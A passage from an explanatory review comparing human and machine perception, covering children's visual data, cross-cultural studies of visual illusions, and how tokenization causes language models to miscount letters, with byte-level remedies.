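The network performed substantially worse with a more usual training objective that hid patches evenly in both frames. The method of moving one patch and comparing predictions was as important as the training. Aw and colleagues describe this method as a small fixed scaffold that evolution might supply, while experience supplies the rest. By their account, human-scale input is enough only for a learner that has the right objective and a built-in way of using what it has learned.

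### Counting what a child has seen

Comparing children with ready-made models requires some estimate of how much each has seen. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) roughly estimated that a child aged four to six has seen about 50 million images. The children in their study already recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet did. Some networks trained on vastly more pictures are also robust, so they concluded that children need comparatively little data to become robust.

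Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, tested children aged three to five on sparse or disrupted pictures of objects, each shown for only 100 milliseconds, which is too short for much feedback in the visual system. The only models that matched or outperformed the children had learned from more examples than a child could have experienced.

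The strength of this point depends on what counts as an image. The chick studies assume that a brain learns from about ten pictures a second. At 4,000 waking hours a year, that is 144 million pictures a year and about 720 million by the age of five, roughly fourteen times Huber and colleagues' figure. CLIP's 400 million pictures are eight times a five-year-old's experience by Huber and colleagues' count, but little more than half of it at the chick studies' rate.

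A child's images differ from a model's in variety as well as number, so neither count alone is enough for a fair comparison. Two glimpses of the same kitchen a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, while two pictures from the web are usually unrelated. A child may see tens of millions of views of a few hundred objects, while an image model may see hundreds of millions of objects once each. Having seen so few objects makes the children's success more impressive, but having so many views of each one may be what makes that success possible, as seems to have been the case for the networks in the chick's box. So far, these studies show that children outperform models trained on a similar number of distinct objects, which could be because children learn better or because their data is richer.

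### Adults who take the same lesson

Teaching adults and networks the same new categories from the same pictures makes the input easier to control. When Malhotra and colleagues did this with their coloured figures, people kept relying on overall shape, while networks used whichever cue predicted the category best.

Networks trained beforehand to favour shape lost that preference on the new figures, perhaps only because retraining overwrote it. To check, the researchers ran a control in which they froze the earlier layers of a shape-biased network, so that new learning could change only how its final layer weighed the existing features. The network still learned to rely on the non-shape cue. The earlier training had evidently made shape more prominent without erasing colour and position, and the final layer used the features that predicted the label. So a learned preference of this kind does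 not work like the human one, which kept people from using a cue they could see.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, raise an objection to such designs. Adults come to the laboratory with a lifetime of visual training, so the experiment's pictures add very little to what they know, but those pictures may be most of what a network has ever seen. Several studies had suggested that one-way networks could barely learn to judge whether two shapes are the same. Funke and colleagues got good results on such tasks from a larger network that had first trained on photographs, so the apparent limit of the architecture was partly due to training.

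The objection is serious for the coloured figures because it leaves the origin of the human preference open, but it does not explain why the network gave up shape so readily after preparation that favoured it. A defender of the diet explanation can reply that a few rounds of training on repainted photographs are a poor imitation of a childhood, and that a network given a better one, such as Lu and colleagues' developmental schedule, might keep its preference for shape. That experiment is feasible and would be more informative than another comparison of adults with ready-made networks. The chick studies avoid the objection altogether, since chicks and networks both start with no visual experience outside the box, but so far they have tested changes of viewing angle much more than conflicts between cues.

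Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows from what it manages to show in a particular test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone asks researchers to apply the same distinction to machines and to design tests so that a difference in score reflects a difference in knowledge. They can give machines human limits, such as blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, or give people a machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels or a very short look.

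By this standard, the embodied chicks and machines are hard to compare, because a simulated chick may tell the objects apart but have no tendency to stay near either. Malhotra and colleagues met the standard better, because they told some participants what kind of feature to look for and those people still struggled.

The caution applies to children as well. Frank and colleagues tested their models by having them choose among four photographs, but scored the children on what parents had noticed. Laboratory tests find signs that infants understand some common nouns at six to nine months, long before most parents would report it. Frank and colleagues list this as one possible reason for the late spurt, since some of what looks like faster learning in the second year may be knowledge that children already had but could not show before.

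## Visual illusions in people raised in different environments

Some adults who come to a laboratory grew up among rectangular buildings and printed pictures, and others grew up in villages of round huts. They have the same kind of brain, so if they make different mistakes about the same drawing, the likely cause is a difference in what they have seen.

Visual illusions suit this comparison because people make these mistakes reliably, even when they know better. If upbringing changes the illusions, there is evidence for the training-diet explanation from people as well as from networks. Upbringing could change an illusion in several ways. Experience might create the illusion, so that people without that experience never see it, or it might only make the illusion stronger or weaker. Or the picture might allow two readings, and experience might determine which one a person notices first.

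### Lines, fins and corners

The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described the most famous case in 1889. His figure has two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the line, like arrowheads, and on the other they splay outwards. To most readers of psychology textbooks, the line with splayed fins looks longer, even after they have measured both.

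Researchers measure the illusion's strength by varying the lengths until the two lines look equal. If the line with arrowheads has to be 12 centimetres long to match a 10-centimetre line with splayed fins, the illusion has a strength of 20%.

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits published a six-year study of nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies, from Illinois to the Kalahari Desert. Each person looked at 12 drawings of lines whose lengths differed by varying amounts, and said which line was longer. The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion was 19% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, according to *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006). It was 1% for San foragers in the Kalahari, and Suku children in the Congo did not see the illusion at all.

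Segall and colleagues suspected that carpentry was responsible, and the psychologist Richard Gregory proposed a mechanism. Inside a room, a corner is farther away than the walls around it, and the edges of the ceiling and floor run outwards from its ends like splayed fins. Seen from the street, the outside corner of a building is nearer than the walls around it, and the edges of the roof and base run back from its ends like arrowheads.

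An object's size is proportional to the size of its image multiplied by its distance. So if two lines produce equally long images, the one farther away must be longer. A visual system that had learned this from thousands of corners would also wrongly see a line in a flat drawing as longer if it seemed farther away. The training-diet explanation of the elephant-skinned cat works the same way.

### How much the illusion came to matter

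In a 2010 paper, Joseph Henrich and two co-authors argued that psychologists rely too heavily on "WEIRD" people, those from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Their leading example was the Müller-Lyer results. They called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

Four years earlier, McCauley and Henrich had used the same data to argue against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that the visual system works largely in isolation from a person's beliefs. His favourite evidence was that the two lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. If he was right, scientists' theories would not affect what they saw, so scientists with rival theories could still agree on their observations.

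McCauley and Henrich accepted that a new belief does not immediately remove the illusion, but argued that years of visual experience can. Across the societies, children's scores correlated at 0.81 with adults' scores, so most of the difference between societies was already present by age 11. In South Africa, many more men than women had gone to work in cities and mines, yet men's and women's scores hardly differed, which suggested that what people see as adults matters little. McCauley and Henrich compared the illusion to the difficulty native Japanese speakers have telling the English *r* from *l* because they did not hear the difference when they were young.

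In nine of the twelve societies where Segall and colleagues tested both children and adults, the children were more susceptible to the illusion. This doesn't fit the idea that people learn the illusion from corners in buildings, because it should then grow stronger with more years spent around them.

### Fish, fingers and natural scenes

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion does not come from culture. They begin with animals. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them two equal lines with fins. The fish chose the line with splayed fins, and control tests ruled out a simple preference for the larger figure. Every pigeon, parakeet and capuchin monkey in similar studies showed the illusion, as did horses and almost all the bearded dragons. One study of pet dogs did not find it, although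 dogs probably live in more carpentered surroundings than any other animal.

The horses lived in a barn, so they could have learned from human buildings. The guppies are a better test because they grew up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, and could only have seen its corners from the inside. On Gregory's account, the fish could learn about splayed fins from inside corners alone, but not about arrowheads. Yet they misjudged both kinds of finned line in the expected direction when the researchers paired each with a plain line. This result counts against carpentry and culture as the cause, but not against visual experience in general, because the guppies had been looking at things all their lives.

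The natural world could supply such experience. Howe and Purves (2005) used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in pictures of grass, trees and gentle slopes. They searched the pictures for places that matched the finned lines and looked up the physical length of whatever had produced each match. Lines with splayed fins tended to come from physically longer things. If the visual system judges length by what usually produces a given image, people will see the illusion. Adding scenes with buildings did not strengthen this tendency.

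Training diet could still explain the illusion, but the relevant diet is available to nearly everyone, so it cannot explain why Americans and San foragers should differ. Amir and Firestone add that the bias may have entered the visual system through evolution, as an earlier round of training, instead of being learned by each child. They do not commit to natural scenes as the cause.

They also argue that the illusion doesn't need straight lines. It works with semicircles in place of fins, and with nine dots and no lines. It even works with faces: the gap between two noses looks different depending on whether the people face towards or away from each other. People in every society see others facing towards and away from them.

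The illusion also works by touch. Suzuki and Arashida (1992) had blindfolded people trace the figure, raised in ridges on braille paper, and say which central line felt longer. The line with arrowheads had to be 1.3 times as long as the other for the two to feel equal, compared with 1.28 times in vision. A later study found that people more susceptible to one version were also more susceptible to the other. Gregory's account cannot easily explain this, because touch does not involve a flat projection of a room in which corners appear as fins.

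Other theories better explain the illusion in touch. One is that people cannot fully separate the length of the central line from that of the whole figure, so they perceive a mixture of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-centimetre line has splayed fins that extend 2 centimetres beyond each end, making the whole figure 14 centimetres long. If the whole figure counts for a quarter of the judgement, the line seems to be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 = 11 centimetres long. A 10-centimetre line with arrowheads still seems to be 10 centimetres long, because arrowheads add nothing to the overall length. This mechanism would work with ridges or dots, and it requires no knowledge of corners. Amir and Firestone think that several mechanisms may contribute to the illusion.

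### Seeing for the first time at eight or sixteen

People who gain sight after being blind from birth provide the most direct test of whether visual illusions require visual experience. Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes. A surgeon replaced one of each child's clouded lenses with an artificial one. The child then wore a patch for 48 hours, and soon after it came off, the researchers showed the child several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. All nine children chose the line with splayed fins as longer in every version.

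If the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine choosing the line with splayed fins in any one trial would be 1 in 512. Henrich and others later objected that the sample was tiny, that the measure was crude and that the children might have been able to see earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that nine out of nine is enough to show that the illusion exists, and that the parents had noticed the blindness within months of birth. Some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark or detect a hand moving close to the eye, but that would not have taught them about corners. The measure is limited, though, because a choice between two lines doesn't show whether the illusion was as strong for these children as for others.

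Studies of touch support the result. In two experiments with raised figures, people blind from birth showed the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people did. In one of the experiments, some of the blind participants could not detect light.

Gregory had reported the opposite in a man who became blind in infancy, regained his sight about fifty years later and was mostly immune to such illusions. But this was a single case, and the man's visual system had gone unused for decades, whereas the nine children were all tested under the same conditions.

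Other abilities do seem to depend on early visual experience. Newly sighted children from the same project had trouble separating the objects in a scene and could not match a shape they saw to one they had felt, although they made a human visual error that requires no such experience.

Colour is another example of the effect of early diet. Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) found that children who gained sight late rely more on colour than other children do, and that networks trained without an early colour-poor phase rely on it more than networks trained with one. This is unusually good evidence for the diet explanation, because leaving out similar early input had a similar effect on two very different learners. The networks are needed to isolate the effect of the colour-poor phase, because the late-sighted children missed all early patterned vision. As with Lu and colleagues' developmental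 schedule, though, the phase comes partly from the learner and not only from its environment.

### Rereading the 1966 field data

If a child who has barely seen anything can see the illusion, Segall's results in the Kalahari and the Congo need another explanation. Amir and Firestone reread the original descriptions of each place and found that the houses did not match the theory. The table lists some of these descriptions alongside the strength of the illusion.

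| Group | Strength of the illusion | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Evanston adults | 19% | Highly carpentered |
| Zulu | Slightly above average | Mostly round huts |
| Bété children | 3% | Rectangular |
| San adults | 1% | Semicircular windbreaks |
| Suku children | 0% | Rectangular |

Only the San and Evanston rows fit the carpentry theory. The Suku children, who showed no illusion, lived in almost perfectly rectangular houses. The South African mine workers, who spent their days among rails and tunnels, were also among the least susceptible. The Zulu were more susceptible than most groups, although Gregory had cited them as a people free of such illusions because they lived in round huts.

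Other field studies conflicted with Segall's. In the early 1900s, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found a stronger illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle, than among English people. A 1970 study in South Africa found that rural Xhosa participants were more susceptible than urban ones.

The way Segall and colleagues collected and selected their data also had problems. One tester admitted that he had come to expect certain answers and felt an urge to ask people to reconsider when they gave others. The researchers excluded participants whose answers looked confused, who made up more than half the sample in some societies. One rule excluded anyone who always chose the line with splayed fins, as a person with a very strong illusion would. Segall and colleagues noted that the Zulu would have scored closer to the Western groups if everyone had been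 included.

McCauley and Henrich had defended the methods, pointing out that the fieldworkers knew the communities well and had a 70-page manual. The comparison lines were red and did not touch the black fins, which made the question easy to translate. They also thought that the African farming societies would have varied more among themselves if translation problems had produced the differences. These points make it less likely that misunderstanding explains the whole pattern, but they don't address the exclusions or the rectangular houses.

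Amir and Firestone do not claim to explain every group's score. The strength of the illusion may well vary somewhat between societies, but the 1966 data are too unreliable to show how much. Those data also give little support to the claim that buildings create the illusion.

### Rectangles or circles

A newer study in Namibia gives stronger evidence that upbringing matters. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, Ivan Kroupin and colleagues tested people in the United States and the United Kingdom, Himba people in traditional villages, where the huts tend to be round, and Namibians living in a town. They showed each person the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern of lines in which people can see either rectangles, like the panels of a ceiling, or circles. After the first answer, they asked whether the person could see any other shapes. The table gives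 the percentage of people who gave each answer, as reported by blue News in *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025).

| | Only rectangles | Rectangles, then circles | Circles, then rectangles | Only circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | 81 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Namibian town | The rest | 13 | 67 | 19 |
| Himba villages | Under 2 | Under 3 | 48 | 48 |

Among the US and UK participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of the Himba villagers saw only circles or saw them first. The people from the town fell in between, as expected if exposure to right angles matters. One villager saw circles but also said there were "houses" in the picture.

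Both shapes are in the picture, so neither answer is a mistake. About half of the villagers found the rectangles when asked to look again, which suggests that experience affected which shape they noticed first but did not prevent them from seeing the other. The people who reported only one shape may have been unable to see the second, or they may have stopped looking once they had an answer.

The study cannot show which part of people's upbringing was responsible. Villagers in Namibia and city dwellers in Britain differ in the shape of their houses, but also in schooling, language and exposure to printed pictures. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* makes the same point and describes the study as a preprint that other researchers had not yet reviewed.

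### Illusions that villagers do not see

The best recent support for the claim that experience creates illusions comes from a study that used a wider set of pictures. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Muller-Lyer*) compared the same three kinds of community and present their results as a challenge to Amir and Firestone. The study used six illusions, according to Rogers (2025, *Culture literally changes how we see the world*).

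In the café wall illusion, rows of dark and light tiles make the parallel lines between them seem to slope. In another illusion, smooth wavy lines look like zigzags. Most of the Himba villagers saw the parallel lines as parallel and the wavy lines as wavy. The groups also differed on *amodal completion*, the tendency to see a partly hidden shape as whole. According to *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, a preprint on a wider set of illusions, villagers often failed to see things that were obvious to US and UK participants, and the reverse also happened.

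If these results hold up, some people make no error on pictures that mislead most city dwellers. But the study does not establish how the villagers' eyes and brains processed the picture before they answered. Someone who has seen few drawings may describe the lines themselves, while someone used to drawings may describe the impression they give. The arguments that weakened the carpentry theory would help here too. If newly sighted children also saw the café wall lines as sloping, people would start out with the illusion, and growing up in a village would have to weaken it. If the children saw the lines as parallel, the case for experience as the cause would be much stronger. Amir and Firestone's review covers several illusions besides the Müller-Lyer, but its evidence from late-sighted children on illusions of size and length is limited to the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions.

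### A circle among circles

Upbringing affects how strongly people see the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles do. Himba adults see the illusion more weakly than English adults, so they judge size more accurately.

Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment on the Development of the Ebbinghaus Illusion*, tested 336 people to find out when the difference appears. Children in the United Kingdom showed a strong illusion from the age of seven or eight. Himba children in traditional villages showed none until they were nine or ten, and after that it remained weaker for them than for people in the UK. At every age, children from the nearest town were more susceptible than the village children.

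The illusion also appears in the villages, so growing up in a city cannot be necessary for it. An urban upbringing seems to make it appear earlier and more strongly. Amir and Firestone add that guppies, which prefer to swim through larger holes, choose the hole that looks larger because small circles surround it.

According to Goldsmiths' *Urban living and access to schooling shapes how kids perceive size*, Bremner thinks that cluttered surroundings and formal schooling both change how much people take context into account. Pictures and printed materials become especially important at about the age when the two groups of children diverge. PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* reports that Falk Huettig and his colleagues found in a large sample that learning to read did not affect the illusions they tested. This is evidence against part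 of Bremner's idea, but schooling involves much more than reading, including years of looking at diagrams, so it could still be a cause.

Another study found a stronger illusion among Himba villagers who had visited a town even once. Amir and Firestone point out that the researchers did not choose who went. Some had gone for health care, for example, and may have differed from the others in ways that affected the test. The illusion was also no stronger among those who had visited more often, although it should have been if seeing the town had caused the difference.

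Scientific American reports that Michael Frank and his colleagues found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion between people in the United States and China. Both countries are industrialized, so the comparison provides little evidence about differences between villages and cities. It shows that people from very different cultures can experience the illusion about equally strongly.

### An illusion that reading creates

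Amir and Firestone also describe an illusion that almost certainly comes from experience. If meaningless patches replace the middle letters of a word, as in *h##d*, readers who are far enough away may see *head*, *hand* or *hard*. A similar effect occurs in Arabic, but only for people who know Arabic, because nobody could see the missing letters without having learned them first.

Firestone tested whether people use a sentence's meaning to fill in missing letters. He showed them "She w##t to the doctor for a w##t on her foot", and they reported seeing "She west to the doctor for a west on her foot" rather than *went* and *wart*. They apparently filled the gaps with letters that often go together, even when the result was nonsense.

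The machine errors that the diet explanation was meant to cover have much the same form. The learner picks up a frequent pattern, applies it to damaged input and gives an answer that its own knowledge of the subject should rule out. Amir and Firestone regard the case as marginal because it concerns a recent invention instead of a basic part of vision. But that makes it more relevant to machines, since image classifiers and language models also learn from things people made recently, such as labelled photographs and written text.

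### What illusions predict for networks

The upbringings compared in these studies differ much less from one another than a childhood differs from training on a million labelled photographs. Villagers and city dwellers both see solid objects move, and can walk around them and pick them up. So a weak effect of upbringing on an illusion doesn't show that a person raised on still photographs would see the world as other people do.

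People can see the Müller-Lyer illusion without prior visual experience, so its cause may lie in some part of the human learner that a network doesn't share. In that case, a network might lack the illusion even after being given a child's experience. But it might still learn the illusion from photographs of natural scenes, which carry the same bias. A match with people would therefore not show whether the network shares the human cause or learned the illusion from its training images. The training diet would be the likely cause only if the network lacked the illusion before training and showed it afterwards. Amir and Firestone mention a 2013 model, built to resemble the part of the brain that recognises objects, that also shows the illusion. They take this as a sign that the structure of the visual system may produce it.

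When experience changes only the strength of an error, as it seems to for the Ebbinghaus illusion, retraining should reduce the error without removing it. Like the toy network with the weakened texture signal, the retrained network could then get ordinary test pictures right but make the mistake again when the misleading context is stronger.

Researchers need to look beyond a network's top answer to tell whether it missed an object or only ranked it lower. The elephant-skinned cat contains evidence for both animals, as the Coffer pattern contains two kinds of shape. A network that answers "elephant" might still have recognised the cat and ranked it second, just as half of the Himba villagers found the rectangles when asked again. But in Geirhos and colleagues' example, none of ResNet-50's top three guesses was a cat. For that picture, at least, ResNet-50 was further from the human answer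 than a person who merely notices the texture first.

Kroupin and colleagues' Coffer paper raises a further problem for comparisons between people and machines. Networks learn mostly from photographs of urban surroundings, and most of the people researchers compare them with come from urban surroundings too. A network that detected only rectangles in the Coffer pattern would match 81% of the US and UK participants but almost none of the Himba villagers in rural Namibia, so the same architecture and training diet would seem human or alien depending on the comparison group.

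## Language model errors that come from splitting text into tokens

Until recently, chatbots that could summarise a novel miscounted the *r*s in "strawberry". The first cause to suspect is the input format, because language models do not receive text as letters.

### How a word becomes a few numbers

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the *tokenizer* cuts it into *tokens*, which are often parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Most tokenizers build the list by *byte-pair encoding*, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes as learning tokens from how often they occur. The method starts with single characters, then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text and adds the merged pair to the list.

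Suppose the text contains "berry" twice and "merry" once. The pairs *er*, *rr* and *ry* each occur three times. If the program merges *er* first, it can then build *err* and *erry*, which also occur three times, and finally *berry*, which occurs twice. After four merges, "berry" is one token and "merry" is two, *m* and *erry*.

A full-sized tokenizer might split "strawberry" into *straw* and *berry* and give the model a number for each, say 8214 and 19307. The number 19307 doesn't show that *berry* contains two *r*s. According to *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, an openly available model, has 248,320 entries, and its English tokens average 4.35 characters.

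A model that reads text as tokens could still count letters in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of *r*s in a word is the sum of the number in each of its tokens. For *strawberry*, that is one in *straw* and two in *berry*. A model that had learned the right count for every token could add them up. But it would have to learn those counts from text, and people seldom write down how a word is spelled, since any reader can see it.

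### When a network learns to spell

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) compare spelling to common sense, which writers also leave out because everyone has it. Text still contains some hints about spelling, for example when a typing error makes the tokenizer split a familiar word into smaller pieces. To find out how long a network needs to learn spelling from such hints, the researchers trained small transformers on 19 artificial editing tasks. Seven dealt with whole words, such as reversing the word order of a sentence, and twelve required working with letters, such as removing every *r*. None of the tasks involved counting.

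The words were random strings of 4, 6 or 8 letters, each a single token, and the vocabulary ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. A word that lost a letter no longer matched any token, so the tokenizer split it into single letters. The network therefore often had a token on one side of a task and separate letters on the other, and it had to learn from many such pairs which letters each token contained.

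Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for much of training and then rose suddenly. Larger vocabularies and longer words delayed the rise. Cosma and colleagues also built a version with a small extra module that gives the model access to each token's letters. The table gives the training step at which the models became able to do the letter tasks with four-letter words.

| Size of network | 8,192 words | 16,384 words | 8,192 words, with letter module | 16,384 words, with letter module |
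|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million weights | Not within 750,000 | Not within 750,000 | 77,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million weights | 180,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million weights | 81,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |

A network fifteen times larger learned the smaller vocabulary about as quickly as the smallest network with the module, so a large increase in size can make up for missing information about letters.

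Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with *percolation*, a theory of how separate links join into one connected web. Each link ties a token to one of its letters. A few links are just isolated facts, but past a threshold most of them connect and the ability spreads to nearly every word. The theory predicts that learning time grows with the square root of the vocabulary size times the word length, so doubling the vocabulary should make learning take about 1.41 times as long. In the two larger networks without the module, learning took 1.44 and 1.36 times as long.

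Learning the letters was harder with real text. When the researchers used Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, only the network with the module learned the letters during training. These networks were thousands of times smaller than a commercial model, so the experiment explains why models learn spelling late but doesn't show when a large model learns it.

### Miscounting things that arrive whole

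Tokenization is only one cause of these errors. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, tested many language models on locating and counting letters in words. On questions about position, such as which letter comes fourth, models did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, as one would expect if long tokens hide their letters. On counting questions, accuracy depended less on how the tokenizer split the word than on how many times the letter occurred.

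Models also miscount when spelling is irrelevant. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small open models how many times a word appeared in a list and found that tokenization explained none of their errors. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could recover the correct count almost perfectly, even in the layers where the wrong answer formed. A block of units about nine tenths of the way through the network then replaced the count with a fixed wrong answer, and disabling that block changed the output.

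To test whether splitting items into more tokens makes them harder to count, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) compared lists of ordinary items with lists of random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. Every model counted the random strings more accurately, but the comparison is flawed because random strings are also easier to tell apart.

Small models may not be counting letters when asked to. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually one, when asked to count a letter, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Letter counting requires both recovering the spelling and keeping a tally, and a better input format should help mainly with the first.

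### Teaching spelling, spelling out and reading bytes

The simplest fix is to give models more evidence about spelling. Cosma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yidan Zhang and Zhenan He, who found that further training on text editing greatly improved models on such tasks without harming their general abilities. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how words were split, so the same word might appear as *straw* and *berry* in one passage and as *st*, *raw* and *berry* in another. This gave the network repeated evidence of what the larger tokens contain. The models learned details of spelling that ordinary tokenization hides, with no change to the network's structure.

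A second repair is to have the model spell the word out before counting, so that each letter becomes its own token. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) shows the reasoning of a model counting the *r*s in "strawberrry", spelled with an extra *r*. The model listed eleven letters, found *r* at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and answered four. It also wrote, wrongly, that "strawberry" normally has two *r*s, so its list was more reliable than its memory. The method depends on the model having learned to spell each token.

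The third repair removes tokens. Computers store text as *bytes*, numbers from 0 to 255, with one byte for each English letter and three for most Chinese characters. A model that reads bytes receives every letter separately, but its input is about four times as long. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reduces the computation this requires by grouping bytes into patches, with small networks at either end that convert between patches and bytes. Its tests included CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as spelling a word, swapping two letters and replacing one word with another.

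The byte model scored 54.1% on CUTE, compared with 27.5% for a token model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Llama 3.1, trained on sixteen times as much, scored 20.0%, so more text alone did not close the gap. The byte model got 99.9% right on spelling, compared with 1.1% for the token model, but on inserting a letter they got 7.6% and 7.5%. Receiving the letters evidently does not give a model every skill that uses them. According to the paper, the token models might also have done better with prompts written for them.

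Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, later used a simpler design without patches. They trained byte and token models at five sizes on about the same amount of text, and the byte models scored above 99% on CUTE at every size. Besides their input, the byte models differed in having a special early phase of training and extra features for combining neighbouring bytes. They also used more computation, and with equal computation the token models predicted text better.

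Zhang and colleagues came closer to changing only the input format. They took the trained Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights and deleted every merged token from its list, leaving only single bytes and a few special symbols. They then started further training from its other weights. Its CUTE score without written reasoning before the answer rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. Some of the improvement may come from the new training material, which included dictionaries of Chinese characters and words.

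| Byte model | Token model's CUTE score | Byte model's CUTE score |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of bytes, 8 billion weights | 27.5 | 54.1 |
| Plain bytes, 200 million weights | 69.9 | 99.2 |
| Plain bytes, 3 billion weights | 80.8 | 99.9 |
| Converted from tokens, 27 billion weights | 75.2 | 84.0 |

Only the two scores within a row can be compared. A token model with 3 billion weights would probably not beat one with 8 billion by 53 points unless the testing or training differed.

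After the conversion, Zhang and colleagues' model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. It also scored 4 to 6 points lower on several general tests and lost some information about Chinese characters, such as their pronunciation and number of strokes.

### How the leading models do now

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now count the *r*'s in "strawberry" correctly when asked directly. Variations of the question still caused mistakes in November 2025. Gemini miscounted when the word had an extra *r* and the question included a confusing remark in parentheses, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 got other versions wrong.

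These were a few hand-picked examples from models that have since been replaced, so they don't show how often today's leading models fail. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If they did, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general, and a made-up word is a better test.

### Adults who never learned an alphabet

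People can also speak a language fluently without being able to split its words into sounds. For *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*, Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979) went to a poor farming district of Portugal and tested 30 adults who could not read and 30 from similar backgrounds who had learned to read at 15 or older. Each person had to remove the first sound of a spoken word or add one at the start, such as turning "purso" into "urso", the Portuguese for "bear". Someone might solve that by thinking of a real word that sounds similar, so the fairest test used only nonsense, such as turning "osa" into "posa".

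On the nonsense items, the adults who could not read got 19% right, while the late readers got 72% right. Half of the non-readers failed every item, and none of the late readers did. The trouble was mainly with single sounds. In a related experiment, 12 other non-readers correctly reversed the order of two syllables 48% of the time but the order of two sounds only 9% of the time.

The non-readers might have differed from the readers in some other way that had kept them from learning. Read, Zhang and colleagues (1986), in *The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing*, largely avoided this problem by testing people in Beijing who could all read. Eighteen knew only Chinese characters, each of which stands for a whole syllable. Twelve had also learned pinyin, which spells Chinese in Roman letters and which schools began teaching in 1958. On nonsense syllables,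 the group that knew only characters got 21% right and the pinyin group got 83%. The groups still differed in average age (49 and 33) and schooling (7 and 10 years). Some people who had learned pinyin but could barely read it any more did well, which suggests that the skill outlasts the ability to read pinyin.

These results are some of the best human evidence for the diet explanation. Everyone tested had a human brain and spoke their language fluently, but those who had never read a script that divides words into single sounds failed at a task that seems trivial to alphabetic readers. A reader who knows only characters resembles a model that receives only tokens, since both work with symbols for whole chunks. Trying again straight away with a different sound seldom helped the character-only readers. Among the thirteen who did so, the median change in score was zero, although one person went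 from one correct answer to ten out of ten.

The two cases differ in their input. People who cannot read still hear the sounds and can tell *cat* from *bat*, but they lack a way to treat the differing sound as a separate piece. A model that receives *berry* as one number gets no letters and must infer them. The human failure is also less complete than the 1979 scores suggest. Bertelson, De Gelder and colleagues (1989) found that adults in Brazil who could not read had some success at judging rhymes and removing an opening vowel. The remedies also differ in how well they work, since a person who has learned an alphabet can usually insert a letter into a word, while the 2024 byte model almost never could.

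### Architecture or diet

A tokenizer determines the form in which text reaches a network, so it is part of the input format and therefore of the training diet. It also resembles an architecture, because engineers choose it before training, the model keeps it afterward, and much of the network is built around it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the merged tokens, the language part of their model shrank from 26.9 billion weights to 24.4 billion.

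The choice of tokenizer affects a model's scores even before training. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines *bits per byte*, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. An untrained model that gives every byte the same probability needs 8 bits per byte. One with 65,536 equally likely tokens needs 16 bits per token, but if its tokens average four bytes, that is only 4 bits per byte. It therefore scores twice as well without having learned anything. On English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

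The tokenizer is learned from data, since its merges come from counting pairs in text. Like evolution in Zador's account, it is an earlier round of learning whose result later training cannot change. A network can also learn to do part of the tokenizer's work. When one of Wang and colleagues' byte models copied a string of words with the spaces removed, its middle layers relied mostly on a few positions near the ends of the words. The researchers then averaged the bytes into chunks in 7 of its 28 layers, and the model's performance barely changed.

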